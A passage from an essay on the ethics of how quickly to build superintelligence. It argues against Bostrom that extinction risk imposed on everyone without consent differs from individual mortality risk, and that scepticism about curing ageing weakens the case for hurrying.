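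Bostrom discusses one reason for this, that old people care about their grandchildren. He answers that young people love their grandparents too, so the two kinds of concern may roughly cancel out. That may be true of a choice between earlier and later dates, but extinction would leave no survivors, whereas when people die of old age, others remain to look after their children and carry on their work. A man might accept an operation with a 20% chance of killing him and still refuse a 20% chance that he, his family and everyone they have ever met would die on the same day. A surgical patient also consents to the risk and takes it alone, while a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would have refused it.

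These objections don't make the daily deaths unimportant. If a superintelligence could prevent them, someone who opposes building it should admit that waiting has victims. But if the critics of transhumanism are right that the cure for ageing is wish-fulfilment, they weaken the argument for hurrying. The bottom row of the last table shows this case, where there is no reason to hurry and the 8.2 million expected deaths that support caution remain.
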